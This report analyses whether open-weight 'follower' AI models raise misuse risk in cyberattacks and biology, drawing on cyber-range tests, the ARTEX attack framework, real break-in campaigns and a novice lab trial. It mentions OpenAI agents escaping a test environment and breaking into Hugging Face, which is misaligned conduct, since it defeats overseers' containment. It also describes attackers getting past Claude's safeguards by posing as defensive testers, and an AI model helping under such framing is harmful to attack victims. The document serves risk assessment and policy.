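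On 17 August, three days after GLM-5.3 launched, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, linked to its launch page and wrote that open-weight models with cyber skills at or near the best available would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI competes with Z.ai too, and weeks earlier its own agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face.

That break-in also showed that strict safeguards can hinder defenders. According to Axios, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate it after the safeguards on American frontier models stopped those models from helping. Z.ai argues that small security teams and open-source developers should have strong defensive tools too, not only the few organisations that closed companies approve. A safeguard that blocks every request to build an exploit will score well on a refusal test, but it will also block people trying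 to fix the flaw.

### Precautions by other developers

OpenAI has run one of the more realistic safety tests for an open release. It delayed its open-weight model gpt-oss in July 2025, fine-tuned a copy to perform malicious tasks, and measured what that copy could do. This tests what an attacker could do with the model after some work, so the result doesn't depend on refusals that users can remove. Since the release, people have made hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without its guardrails. OpenAI is a leader, but any developer of an open-weight model could run the same test.

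OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss did not pose "substantially" greater danger than existing models, open or closed, and released it. Özcan and colleagues object that this standard changes as new models are released. They also note that DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models of similar capability within weeks without presenting a comparable evaluation.

Comparing a new model with existing ones is a reasonable way to estimate marginal risk, but if every developer does this, small increases can add up unnoticed. Suppose five companies each release a model slightly more dangerous than the last. Each could truthfully say that its model added little, yet the fifth could be far more dangerous than anything available before the first. Testing each model against a fixed level of capability would catch this increase.

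Beam's developers relied partly on such a comparison. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) rates the model's cyber risk as Limited because its abilities are consistent with those of comparable open-weight models and would not shift the balance between attackers and defenders. Beam is weaker at cyberattacks than the leading open-weight models, so the report is probably right that it adds little risk, but this depends on someone else having already released a stronger model.

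A closed follower such as Amazon doesn't face this problem, because it can vet customers, run classifiers, monitor accounts and patch weaknesses. These defences don't require a model as good as the leader's. Smaller developers may not need to build their own classifiers. Mistral has released one called Shieldstral, which screens text and images against rules written in ordinary language, and claims it performs as well as models seven times its size.

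Far.ai's results for Grok and Gemini show that a company can keep its weights private and still leave many ways around its safeguards. A closed follower with little money or little interest in safety could be easier to misuse than a leader, though still easier to correct than an open-weight model.

### Which model matters for misuse

Someone planning an attack needs a model that is capable enough to help and doesn't refuse. If the leader's model reliably refuses, the attacker's best choice is the most capable model without effective safeguards, which in 2026 was often an open-weight follower. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI has similarly said that the most capable models are not the ones that pose the most risk.

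Suppose people make 1,000 attempts a year, spread evenly over the year, to get AI help with a harmful task that the leader's model can do. If the leader's safeguards let 1% through, its model assists 10 attempts a year.

Suppose that a follower releases an equally useful model four months into the year, with no effective safeguards. Four months is the lag that AISI measured for GLM-5.2 on separate cyber tasks. In the first four months, people make about 333 attempts, and the leader's model assists about 3 of them. In the remaining eight months, they make about 667 attempts and use the follower's model for all of them, and it assists every one. The total for the year is about 670 assisted attempts instead of 10.

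This assumes that the follower's model is good enough for every attempt. Let *q* be the share of attempts for which it is good enough, and suppose that people take the rest to the leader's model. The follower's model then assists 667*q* attempts, but the leader's would have assisted 1% of those anyway, so the follower adds about 660*q*:

total assisted attempts = 10 + 660*q*

| Share of attempts for which the follower's model is good enough | Assisted attempts in the year |
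|---|---|
| 100% | 670 |
| 50% | 340 |
| 10% | 76 |
| 1% | About 17 |
| 0% | 10 |

The follower doubles the total assistance once its model is good enough for about 1.5% of attempts. On these numbers, a follower could be much weaker than the leader and still account for most of the assistance.

Counting attempts this way treats them all as equally serious, and a defender of the leader-only view should object to that. Suppose that 10 of the 1,000 attempts could each kill thousands of people, the other 990 are minor, and only the leader's model is good enough to help with those 10. The follower's model could then assist hundreds of minor attempts without adding to the risk of catastrophe. If it became good enough to help with the 10 as well, it would assist about 7 of them in its eight months, while the leader's model alone would be expected to assist 0.1 of them over a whole year. The follower's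 effect on catastrophic risk therefore depends on whether its model is good enough for the most serious attempts, and the answer may differ between cyberattacks and biology.

The result also depends on the 1% figure for the leader. If the leader's safeguards let 30% of attempts through, its model alone would assist 300 a year, and an equally capable unguarded follower would add about 467 instead of 660, for a total of about 767. As the leader's safeguards get worse, the follower makes less difference, which is the situation that premise (c) of the leader-only argument describes.

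Safeguards that rarely fail on a single request can still fail against someone who keeps trying. If each request had an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The developer of a closed model can prevent this by noticing the repeated attempts and suspending the account, but can't do so when people run downloaded weights themselves.

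Also, not every assisted attempt would cause additional harm, because some people would fail even with a model's help and others would have succeeded without it. If only one in a hundred assisted attempts caused additional harm, the 670 would become about 7 and the leader's 10 would become 0.1, but the ratio between them would stay the same.

A longer lag reduces the first-year total but does not affect later years. With a seven-month lag, the follower's model would be available for only five months of the first year, and the total would be about 420. In the second year, an open-weight model would be available for all 12 months and could assist all 1,000 attempts, unless defenders had by then made the task itself harder.

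## What can follower models do in cyberattacks?

By the end of 2026, the best follower models could break into a small, badly defended company network with no human directing them. Criminals had also used follower models against banks and other real organisations. Only models from OpenAI, a leader, had broken into a well-defended network, and they did it in a simulation with some protections switched off.

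### The Last Ones

AISI's 32-step simulated attack, on which GLM-5.2 stalled, is called The Last Ones. It takes place on a cyber range, a practice network that experts build with security flaws to test attackers. The range has about 20 computers in four subnets, or separate sections of the network. The model starts with access to the network and must complete the steps in order.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 runs in April 2026. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on 16 July, finished it in 1 of 10. If the threshold is finishing the attack at least once, a follower crossed it about three months after a leader.

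Ten runs per model are too few to rank K3 and Mythos Preview. If both had the same success rate, chance would produce a gap at least this large in Mythos Preview's favour about 29% of the time. K3's true rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The gap between K3 and the best leading models is much clearer. By July, four publicly released closed models had finished The Last Ones, and the two most reliable did so in 6 and 7 of 10 runs. If K3 and the more reliable of those two had the same success rate, chance would produce a split of 7 to 1 or wider only about 1% of the time.

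How much that unreliability matters depends on what the attacker wants. An attacker targeting one particular network would need about 22 attempts to have a 90% chance of getting in with a model that succeeds 10% of the time, and two attempts with a model that succeeds 70% of the time. On a real network, each failure might also alert the defenders. An attacker who will take any victim can move on after a failed attempt. Against 100 networks as weak as this one, the 10% model would break into about 10 and the 70% model into about 70.

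The range is also easier than most real networks in some respects. It has no active defenders or defensive tools, setting off alarms carries no penalty, and its designers deliberately included a route to the goal. AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 can attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" by itself if someone directs it to and gives it initial access to the network.

### Writing exploits and keeping an attack going

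K3 did much worse at writing exploits. ExploitBench, the benchmark of attacks on Chrome's JavaScript engine, scores a model on how far it gets through the steps of an attack. The model first has to reach the flawed code and make the program crash. It then has to gain the ability to read and write the program's memory at will, take over the order in which the program runs its instructions, and finally run any code the attacker likes. This last step, called arbitrary code execution, gives the attacker control of the target.

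| Model | Average step reached on The Last Ones, out of 32 | ExploitBench score | Tasks with full code execution, out of 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | 24% | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 32% | 0 |
| Most cyber-capable American models (average) | 28.5 | 76% | 20 |

ExploitBench gives the model the location of the flaw. OpenAI's Critical level requires exploits for unknown flaws, so a model that never completes an exploit for a known flaw is far from reaching Critical by that route.

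The comparison with the American models is preliminary. The way Moonshot hosted K3 limited the evaluators to a few tests, and K3's overall cyber score rests on ExploitBench alone. AISI and CAISI also switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure the most each model could do. Members of the public who asked those models for an exploit would face the safeguards, while K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks. For them, the gap between K3 and the leaders would be smaller than the table suggests, and K3 might be the more useful model.

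K3 built no complete exploits, but GLM-5.3, a follower model released the next month, built them in about 12% of its attempts in Anthropic's tests. Anthropic ran its own version of ExploitBench, so this rate is not directly comparable with the American models' 20 out of 41.

The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.2 independently and found a different weakness. *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026) describes how Irregular ran the model on its own servers against three sets of tests. The first, Atomic Tasks, contains self-contained technical problems. GLM-5.2 solved three that required it to exploit a system in several stages, debug at a low level and change its approach when the first one failed. It also showed skill in reverse engineering, reasoning about cryptography and attacks that corrupt a program's memory.

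The second set, CyScenarioBench, consists of attacks with many dependent stages, and GLM-5.2 solved none of them. It often finished the early reconnaissance or got a first foothold but then failed to complete the remaining steps. It also solved nothing in FrontierCyber, where a model must look for flaws in real targets with no set path, though it did some relevant partial work. Overall, Irregular rated GLM-5.2 as roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 but less reliable, and noted that those three models did better on the long scenarios.

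AISI's tests did not show why GLM-5.2 stalled, but Irregular's results suggest that it had trouble keeping a long plan going. Later models may overcome this weakness. K3, released a month after GLM-5.2, got six steps further on The Last Ones.

### Did the leaders' filters hold followers back?

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers one explanation for K3's weakness at exploits. Michael Kratsios, the American president's science adviser, had accused Moonshot of training K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's model Fable. If Moonshot did rely on Claude's answers, they would have covered general knowledge, programming and agent tasks but very little advanced hacking, because Anthropic's classifiers block such requests. K3 would then match the leaders on ordinary benchmarks and fall behind on exploits.

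American intelligence agencies have since given the first step some support. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, they argued in September that distillation is "the core, not merely a supplement" of how Moonshot and the other accused companies build models. K3's results also fit, since the American models scored far higher with their safeguards off. This shows that the leading models had skills a distiller could not easily have accessed through a public service.

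But the idea fits GLM-5.2 badly, although the agencies accuse Z.ai of distilling too. A filter on hacking requests should keep exploit techniques out of a distilled model but let through general skills such as planning and persistence. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) lists reasoning, coding and agentic abilities among those that distillation may pass on. Irregular found nearly the reverse in GLM-5.2, which had comparable technical depth to the American models on short tasks but did poorly on long ones. CAISI also found GLM-5.2 further behind in general ability than in cybersecurity, whereas a model that hadn't learned hacking techniques should be further behind in cybersecurity.

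K3's result has other possible explanations. Moonshot may have put less effort into training K3 to write exploits, or a company with fewer chips may reach the hardest skills last. To separate these explanations, evaluators would need to compare K3's lag on exploits with its lag on an equally specialised skill that Anthropic doesn't filter.

Even if the filters did cause the gap, a follower can narrow it with its own training, as Z.ai did by training GLM-5.3 to find security flaws. Filters on a leader's model may therefore delay a follower's offensive skills by some months, which helps defenders, but given GLM-5.3, they are unlikely to block those skills permanently.

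### Zero Energy

The leading models had moved on to harder targets. In December 2026 AISI published results from a second range, Zero Energy, which it built with the American security company SpecterOps. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The range imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research, and no one planted a route for attackers to find. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* describes separate login systems for the corporate, management and research parts of the company. Administrators use a dedicated workstation, internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and the computers run software that looks for intruders.

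The model started on a machine with network access but no login for the company's systems. AISI gave it no guidance beyond its goal, which was to recover a scrambled form of the password for the main administrator account in the research section. This would give it control of the Windows computers there.

GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A typical run took 42.6 hours and cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI reported that the models formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour it had not seen in any of its earlier ranges.

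The result agrees with OpenAI's own ratings of High for Sol and Critical for Astra. It also shows how much can change between one flagship model and the next. Leading models differed in how often they finished The Last Ones, but Sol never finished Zero Energy and both versions of Astra always did.

AISI attached many caveats:

- It had disabled the models' safeguards.
- The range had automatic protection on its computers but no security team, human or AI, to respond to an alarm.
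- AISI had switched off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because it didn't work well inside the simulation. The systems also lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.
- A mistake in the range's router let the models pose as machines inside the network, so they could reach the protected services without first breaking into an outer computer.
- The network was small and ran entirely on the company's own premises, which is unusual now that most organisations rely on cloud services.

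Some of these made the task easier. Others only make the results hard to generalise, since a real network may have more weak spots than a simulated one. AISI also thought that a bigger budget, better supporting software or a human steering the model could improve the model's performance.

The most important caveat may be that the range had no security team. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% on short tasks in finding and exploiting flaws, up from Sol's 85%, but it was barely better at evading detection, scoring 52% to Sol's 51%. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concludes that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. A model that is good at breaking in and mediocre at hiding would do better on an unmonitored range than against a company with a competent security team. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy technical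 chief, also warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But he thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could compromise some British company networks by themselves.

Help Net Security reports Zero Energy results for only three models, all from OpenAI, so the test doesn't show how far the best open-weight models would get. Results elsewhere suggest that neither K3 nor GLM-5.2 would finish, since both struggled on a network that had no defences and was deliberately built with a way through.

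### How attackers use ARTEX

Most evidence about real attacks comes from ARTEX, a program that a Chinese security engineer released in July 2026 for penetration testing, in which testers attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. An operator types a goal in ordinary language. ARTEX splits the goal into smaller tasks and hands them to AI agents, which scan the target, look for flaws, try to exploit them and record what they find. It has no AI model of its own but can connect to Claude, GPT, DeepSeek, GLM, Grok or Kimi.

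The developer took the program down from the code-sharing site GitHub on 8 October, after reports of abuse. By then other people had copied it, and versions are still circulating. As with released model weights, the developer could stop issuing updates but could not take back the copies people already had.

On 13 November the FBI warned organisations about ARTEX. Its *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) reports that the copies of ARTEX controlled by attackers most often use Chinese models, and that DeepSeek's cheaper Flash family dominates. It attributes this to the models' capabilities, fairly low cost and "lack of observable guardrails when framed for penetration testing".

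The most detailed evidence on which models operators choose comes from the security company Check Point, which found ten copies of ARTEX whose operators had accidentally left their full databases open. IT-Online's *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks* (2026) reports that Chinese models dominated across the ten, and DeepSeek Flash models appeared most often. Operators had set up American models on three. Check Point saw a model's safeguards take effect only for an operator using Anthropic's Opus 5.5, who then switched to more permissive Chinese models.

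Check Point could look inside only ten of the 2,557 systems that it counted as past or present hosts of ARTEX, or about 0.4%. The sample is also unusual because it contains only operators careless enough to expose their databases. More careful attackers may choose differently.

The number of installations is also a poor guide to the number of attackers. Another security company, Censys, found 1,465 computers with an ARTEX control panel open to the internet in early November. According to the Vietnamese article *Hacker dùng AI miễn phí nhắm vào ngân hàng Đông Nam Á*, these amount to about 815 separate deployments, and Censys cautions that some may belong to legitimate researchers. TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* (2026) reports that 155 of the computers also ran at least one other tool that attackers commonly use. Neither company's count, however,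 includes operators who keep their control panels behind a firewall.

### Attempted and confirmed break-ins

The largest known campaign shows how easily attempted break-ins can be mistaken for successful ones. In October 2026 attackers obtained a credential belonging to ConnectWise, an American company whose backup service has access to its customers' email and files in Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) attributes the campaign to Storm-0940, a group Microsoft considers aligned with the Chinese state. The FBI wrote that the compromise "enabled access" to more than 2,250 tenants (a tenant is one organisation's own area of the cloud), but Microsoft wrote that the group used ARTEX "to attempt to sign-in" to that many, as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Microsoft ties Storm-0940 and ARTEX AI to ConnectWise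 attack* (2026).

The confirmed figures are lower. The security company Huntress verified unauthorised sign-ins at 162 tenants and later found sign-in activity from the attackers' address at almost 1,000, according to iTnews' *Stolen ConnectWise 'SkyKick' credential exposed Microsoft 365 tenants* (2026). Microsoft wrote that most of Storm-0940's targeting failed, though the group gained lasting privileged access at "many organizations", and cautioned that a successful sign-in doesn't prove that anyone took data.

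It is hard to tell how much AI contributed to this campaign. Some of the group's intrusions went from choosing a target to privileged access in under three hours, and its sign-in attempts peaked at 2,900 a minute. An ordinary script can also make thousands of sign-in attempts a minute, and the attackers started with a stolen credential that already worked. The agents probably contributed more after entry, when the group had to examine many different networks at once. Microsoft describes ARTEX as able to use any AI model, so Storm-0940 may have run either a follower's model or a leader's.

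Investigators know much more about the models used in a campaign against South Korean financial companies in September and October. The FBI says the attackers stole the personal information of about 67,000 people. They got in through one bank's service for brokers to check on loan applications and another bank's mobile system for employees. CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) traced the campaign to computers where the attackers had left files publicly accessible. The Paypers' *ARTEX agentic tool used in attacks on Korean banks* (2026) reports that ARTEX ran mainly on DeepSeek's v4.1-flash, and that nobody has confirmed how many organisations were hit.

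The attacker also used Claude Code, Anthropic's program that lets an AI model write and run code, and asked Claude where criminals usually sell stolen Korean data. Claude's part in the break-ins is less certain, because Claude Code can run on other companies' models. Some of the sessions ran on GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6, from the American company xAI. Bot Mutiny's *ARTEX AI and Claude Code Linked to South Korea Bank Hacks* (2026) points out that the reporting doesn't identify which model the other sessions used.

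Check Point's ten databases record what ARTEX did when its operators left it alone. In one campaign, the operators told it to steal the certificates that developers use to sign iPhone apps. Its agents attacked ten online services that sell or distribute these certificates and, according to *ARTEX explained* (Shivam, 2026), stole more than 300. Only three passed the researchers' checks for validity. The agents exploited weaknesses including administrator passwords written into the software and web services that required no login.

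In another campaign, the operators gave ARTEX 292 goals related to cryptocurrency theft. Without further instructions, the agents exchanged 400,791 messages and recorded 230 findings, but earned the attackers nothing. IT-Online reports that agents sometimes mistook a routine server reply for a successful theft. The agents could find a way in but failed to turn it into what the operators wanted, which is consistent with the weakness Irregular found in GLM-5.2.

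Other reports give less detail. Japanese investigators found ARTEX on six foreign servers that were targeting about 80 businesses, according to Republic World's *China-Aligned Hackers Used AI Tool To Target Over 2,250 Cloud Environments Worldwide* (2026). Microsoft has tracked a criminal group in Cambodia that uses ARTEX against banks, but has not published how many the group broke into. CrowdStrike made the largest claim of success, saying that a Chinese group it calls Vapor Panda breached about 140 targets in 11 days, according to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026). Security companies give the same attackers different names, so adding these counts could count some victims twice.

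### Why attackers use weaker models

The operators that Check Point observed mostly chose models weaker than the leaders' most capable ones. There are at least two plausible reasons.

One possible reason for using a weaker model is that it was good enough. The FBI notes that ARTEX does best against systems that get little security attention, such as supplier portals, old services and apps for employees. Breaking into a web service that asks for no login doesn't require a model that can write a Chrome exploit, and an attacker with hundreds of targets has good reason to prefer a cheap model. In AISI's tests, a full-length run of The Last Ones cost about 70 times as much with Claude Opus 4.6 as with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, and DeepSeek sells the Flash models as the cheaper option.

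The other reason is that the leaders' models refuse more often. The operator who abandoned Opus 5.5 did so after its safeguards intervened. This is a single case, but it is what one would expect if attackers look for the most capable model that doesn't refuse. Price may also matter less to some attackers than it seems. Amazon found a group that stole the keys customers use to pay for AI models and used them to search for more keys. An attacker using stolen keys has little reason to save money but still has to get past the safeguards.

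The Korean attacker seems to have used DeepSeek's model through a reseller's service rather than running a downloaded copy, so a hosting company could screen requests and suspend accounts. The weak protection was due partly to hosting companies' choices, not only to the model's open weights.

Attackers have also used leaders' models in serious attacks. In November 2025 Anthropic announced that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude against about 30 targets, including technology companies and government agencies. According to the law firm Paul Weiss, the group got past Claude's safeguards by pretending to be a security company doing defensive testing, and Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the operation by itself. Check Point (2026) describes an attacker who used Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to break into nine Mexican government agencies and take 400 million records. That is far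 more than the 67,000 people whose data the Korean campaign exposed, though one person can have many records.

These cases contradict Scott Bessent, the American Treasury secretary, who told CNBC that AI attacks all come from Chinese models. They also give some support to premise (c) of the leader-only argument, that a follower's model adds nothing to what people can already do, because a group that could trick Claude in 2025 did not need DeepSeek. But the premise gets weaker as leaders improve their safeguards. If a trick that worked on Claude in 2025 fails on Opus 5.5 but still works on a DeepSeek model, the DeepSeek model lets attackers keep an ability they would otherwise have lost.

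### How far this is from catastrophe

The confirmed harm is serious for the victims but far short of a catastrophe. The attackers stole personal data and certificates, gained access to company accounts and forced ConnectWise to take its backup service offline while it investigated.

Claims of larger harm go beyond the evidence. Bessent said that Iran had used a Chinese model in cyberattacks that knocked out refrigeration at French supermarkets. Freedom Bunker's *Chinese-Built AI Hacking Machine Lets Any Idiot Infiltrate Systems* (2026) notes that he offered no evidence that a Chinese model was used, and Chinese state media denied the claim. Outages at American banks, airports and Microsoft's office software began around the time of the FBI's warning, but Stanton (2026) reported in *What is ARTEX?* that no evidence had emerged connecting them to the tool.

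These attackers may have been able to do more harm than stealing data. Criminals who want money and spies who want documents have reasons to leave a victim's systems running, but someone with the same access could delete or disable them. Attackers can also keep their access after the attack. Huntress found that the intruders at one ConnectWise customer had created new passwords for two other programs, valid until 2028. Storm-0940's usual targets include energy companies and the military, where a disruption could endanger lives.

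But attackers have to get from the first weak system to the ones that control something dangerous, and defences still stop them at that step. The FBI reports that ARTEX agents tried several methods to reach the servers that manage a network's logins, and that security software blocked them. The agents also produce a lot of suspicious traffic, which warns defenders, though often with too little time to act. The successes so far suggest that follower models make ordinary break-ins cheaper and more frequent. They are weak evidence about attacks on power grids or hospitals with good security, because investigators have not reported a follower's model carrying one out.

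By the end of 2026, followers' models were good enough to help with real cybercrime, and leaders' models were more capable. The two versions of Astra were the only models known to have solved Zero Energy. Someone who held the leader-only view could fairly say that the most dangerous cyber abilities belonged to a leader, which sold them only with safeguards.

That position depends on how long the abilities stay there. Haigh, citing AISI's estimate that open models trail by four to six months, expects open models with cyber abilities comparable to Astra's to become available during 2027. Astra was released in September 2026, so based on the lag alone they would arrive between January and March, although followers may not manage so large a jump. If they do, an attacker could run such a model without safeguards, as AISI did on Zero Energy, where each successful break-in cost a few hundred dollars.

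## Do follower models cross the biological danger thresholds?

The best follower models of 2026 roughly match leading models that OpenAI had rated High in biology, its level for models that could help novices make known biological threats. The followers probably fall short of the level at which a model could replace top specialists, since Anthropic judged in June 2026 that even its Mythos 5 had not reached it. However, most of the evidence on followers comes from general tests. The one large laboratory trial of novices also did not find that the leading models of mid-2025 helped them much.

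### Why biology favours a fixed threshold

A leading model can weaken a follower's cyberattacks by finding security flaws first, so that software makers can fix them. Biology has no close equivalent. A pathogen's spread depends on the pathogen and the people it infects, not on which model helped make it. A better model reduces the harm only if people have already used it to prepare vaccines or other defences. AI progress also does not make a known pathogen harder to produce.

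This reasoning shows only that a dangerous model would not be safe just because it came second. It does not establish whether any current model is dangerous in this way.

### Novices and experts

Companies distinguish between helping novices with known biological agents and helping experts with novel ones. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) compares the policies of six members as of May 2025. All six had some version of a threshold for significantly helping people with limited scientific expertise, and four (Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) had further thresholds.

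Microsoft's policy rated help to experts and help to low-skilled people on the same scale. A model was Medium if it gave some assistance to an expert working on a known threat, and High if it gave meaningful assistance to an expert working on a novel one. It was Critical if it helped an expert develop a highly dangerous novel threat or significantly lowered the barriers to a known threat for a low-skilled person. Microsoft presumably gave these last two cases the same rating because there are far more low-skilled people than experts, even if each of them is less likely to succeed.

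To help novices, a model mainly has to teach and troubleshoot things that specialists already know. A follower a few months behind can do this if the leader's model could a few months earlier. To help experts working on something new, a model has to contribute knowledge they lack, and each improvement could matter. A lag of a few months protects people better in the expert case, at least until the leaders reach the level needed.

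Amazon, itself a follower, uses a relative threshold for novices, as Meta does. Amazon's test is whether a model helps a non-expert beyond "other publicly available research or tools", so once an open-weight model offers a given amount of help, Amazon could argue that its own model adds nothing if it offers no more.

### Where the leaders stand

OpenAI first applied its High rating for biology and chemistry in July 2025, to ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can use a computer. It called the rating and the accompanying safeguards a precaution, because it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. *BioTIER* (2026), which proposes a test of the biology questions that models should refuse, reports that OpenAI kept the rating for GPT-5.5 and that Google placed Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro below its critical level. Gemini 3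 Pro reached Google's alert threshold, and Google applied precautionary measures to both models.

Anthropic also began with a precaution, putting stricter protections on Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model had reached the company's novice threshold. In 2026 it judged that Mythos Preview had probably crossed CB-1. In June it said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but that the model had not crossed CB-2.

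These judgements rest on more than written tests, on which leading models overtook experts some time ago. The Virology Capabilities Test covers troubleshooting in laboratory work. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and outscored 94% of the experts. OpenAI still rated o3 below High in April 2025, so a follower that beats virologists on this test has not necessarily reached High.

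SecureBio, a nonprofit that works to prevent pandemics, tested GPT-5.5 before its release in April 2026. The model exceeded every human expert score on tests of knowledge. Its results on tasks that required software tools were strong but less conclusive.

### What tests of followers show

The most direct evidence concerns GLM-5.2. SaferAI found it only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks, according to The Next Web, which cited a TechCrunch report. Both closed models date from April 2026. If SaferAI is right, GLM-5.2 is roughly level with the leading models of the previous winter, when OpenAI was already rating its flagship models High.

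CAISI tested how freely GLM-5.2 answered biology questions but not how well it answered them. Its closest measures of ability were two general science tests. On FrontierScience, a set of olympiad-style problems in physics, chemistry and biology, GLM-5.2 scored 74.5% and DeepSeek's V4-Pro scored 73.5%, compared with 79.0% for GPT-5.5 and 83.0% for Mythos Preview. Each score has a standard error of about three points, so chance could explain the difference between GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, all the models scored between 90% and 96%, too close to tell them apart.

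Evidence on other followers is thinner:

- **Kimi K3.** The joint assessment by UK AISI and CAISI focused on cyberattacks.
- **Open-weight models in SecureBio's tests.** SecureBio compared GPT-5.5 with leading open-weight models and put GPT-5.5 first or among the top few on its knowledge tests. That is a ranking, so the open-weight models could have beaten the human experts as well.
- **Beam.** The *Beam Model Technical Report* rates the model's knowledge of chemistry as comparable to that of other open-weight models and no more than general public science. This is the developer's own judgement and does not cover biology.

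In July 2025, Shanghai AI Lab (2025) tested a range of models against its own three-level risk scale. For biological and chemical risks, it could not rule out that most of them belonged in the middle level, the "yellow zone", but it said that firmer claims would need more detailed study. A few weeks later, OpenAI reported that a copy of gpt-oss it had fine-tuned to do harm still performed worse on biology than o3, which was below OpenAI's High threshold. On most of the tests, at least one existing open-weight model came close to the fine-tuned copy.

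By OpenAI's measure, the best open-weight models were below the High threshold in August 2025, ten months before GLM-5.2 came out. Some may have reached that threshold since.

### From matching a model to crossing its threshold

Nobody has published a full assessment of a Chinese open-weight model against OpenAI's or Anthropic's biology thresholds. The claim that these models have crossed a threshold is therefore an inference:

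1. GLM-5.2 performs about as well overall as GPT-5.2, according to CAISI.
2. OpenAI rated its flagship models High in biology and chemistry throughout the period when it released GPT-5.2.
3. So GLM-5.2 has probably reached High too.

The argument is weakest on what the High rating means. OpenAI rated GPT-5.2 High as a precaution, so the model may not have been able to help novices as much as the definition requires. If GLM-5.2 is as capable as GPT-5.2, nobody can safely rule out High for GLM-5.2, but that doesn't show it can help a novice make a weapon.

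A second difficulty is that CAISI's "overall" score combines programming, mathematics and science, so a model could match GPT-5.2 on it while being weaker at laboratory biology. There is some reason to expect this. *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026), from the American nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), calls data a critical bottleneck in AI for biology and expects data gaps to widen the divide between open and proprietary systems. SaferAI's result is stronger support than CAISI's because it covers biology tasks, although the sources for it here are two news reports.

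Written tests can also make models look more alike than they are. Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI examined how eight developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral, test for biological risk. According to Intelligibberish's *AI Labs Grade Their Own Biorisk Homework* (2026), they found that two of the three dominant tests were "now largely saturated", meaning leading models score close to the maximum. A follower that matches those scores may still be well behind. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) adds that good written answers may not predict success in a laboratory.

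Even if a follower model exactly matched a frontier model's ability, there would still be a gap between that ability and actual attacks. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), which models the costs and benefits of releasing open weights, treats the lag between releases, the time attackers take to switch models and the attacks they carry out as separate quantities. The paper is about cyberattacks, where benchmark performance is only the first step towards an attack, and biological attacks involve more steps.

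Testers can get better evidence on open-weight models by removing the refusals and running the tests described in SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. SecureBio needed OpenAI to supply a version of Sol that does not refuse, but testers don't need to ask the developer of an open-weight model.

We cannot yet infer that follower models have crossed CB-1 as Anthropic has applied it. Mythos Preview is the model Anthropic judged had probably crossed it, and GLM-5.2 was well behind that model overall in CAISI's tests. Evaluators have measured lags of four to eight months, so a follower would match Mythos Preview between August and December 2026. It could take longer, because Mythos Preview was an unusually large advance in some areas.

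### Do the models help novices in a laboratory?

A follower that matches a leading model adds danger only if the leading model itself helps people do dangerous biological work. The best test so far is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial run in a Massachusetts laboratory from June to August 2025.

The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and AI models, and 76 to use the internet only. The AI models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers switched off. Over eight weeks of four-hour sessions, participants worked alone on five tasks that imitate parts of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a type used in gene therapy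 that is not known to cause disease. The main outcome was success at three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

| Outcome | Internet and AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Rate the researchers had planned for | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Rate that outside forecasters expected | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |
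| Grew cells successfully, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The AI group did no better on the main outcome. It did better at growing cells and succeeded about six days sooner, but the difference in success rates was statistically significant only among people who attended nearly every session.

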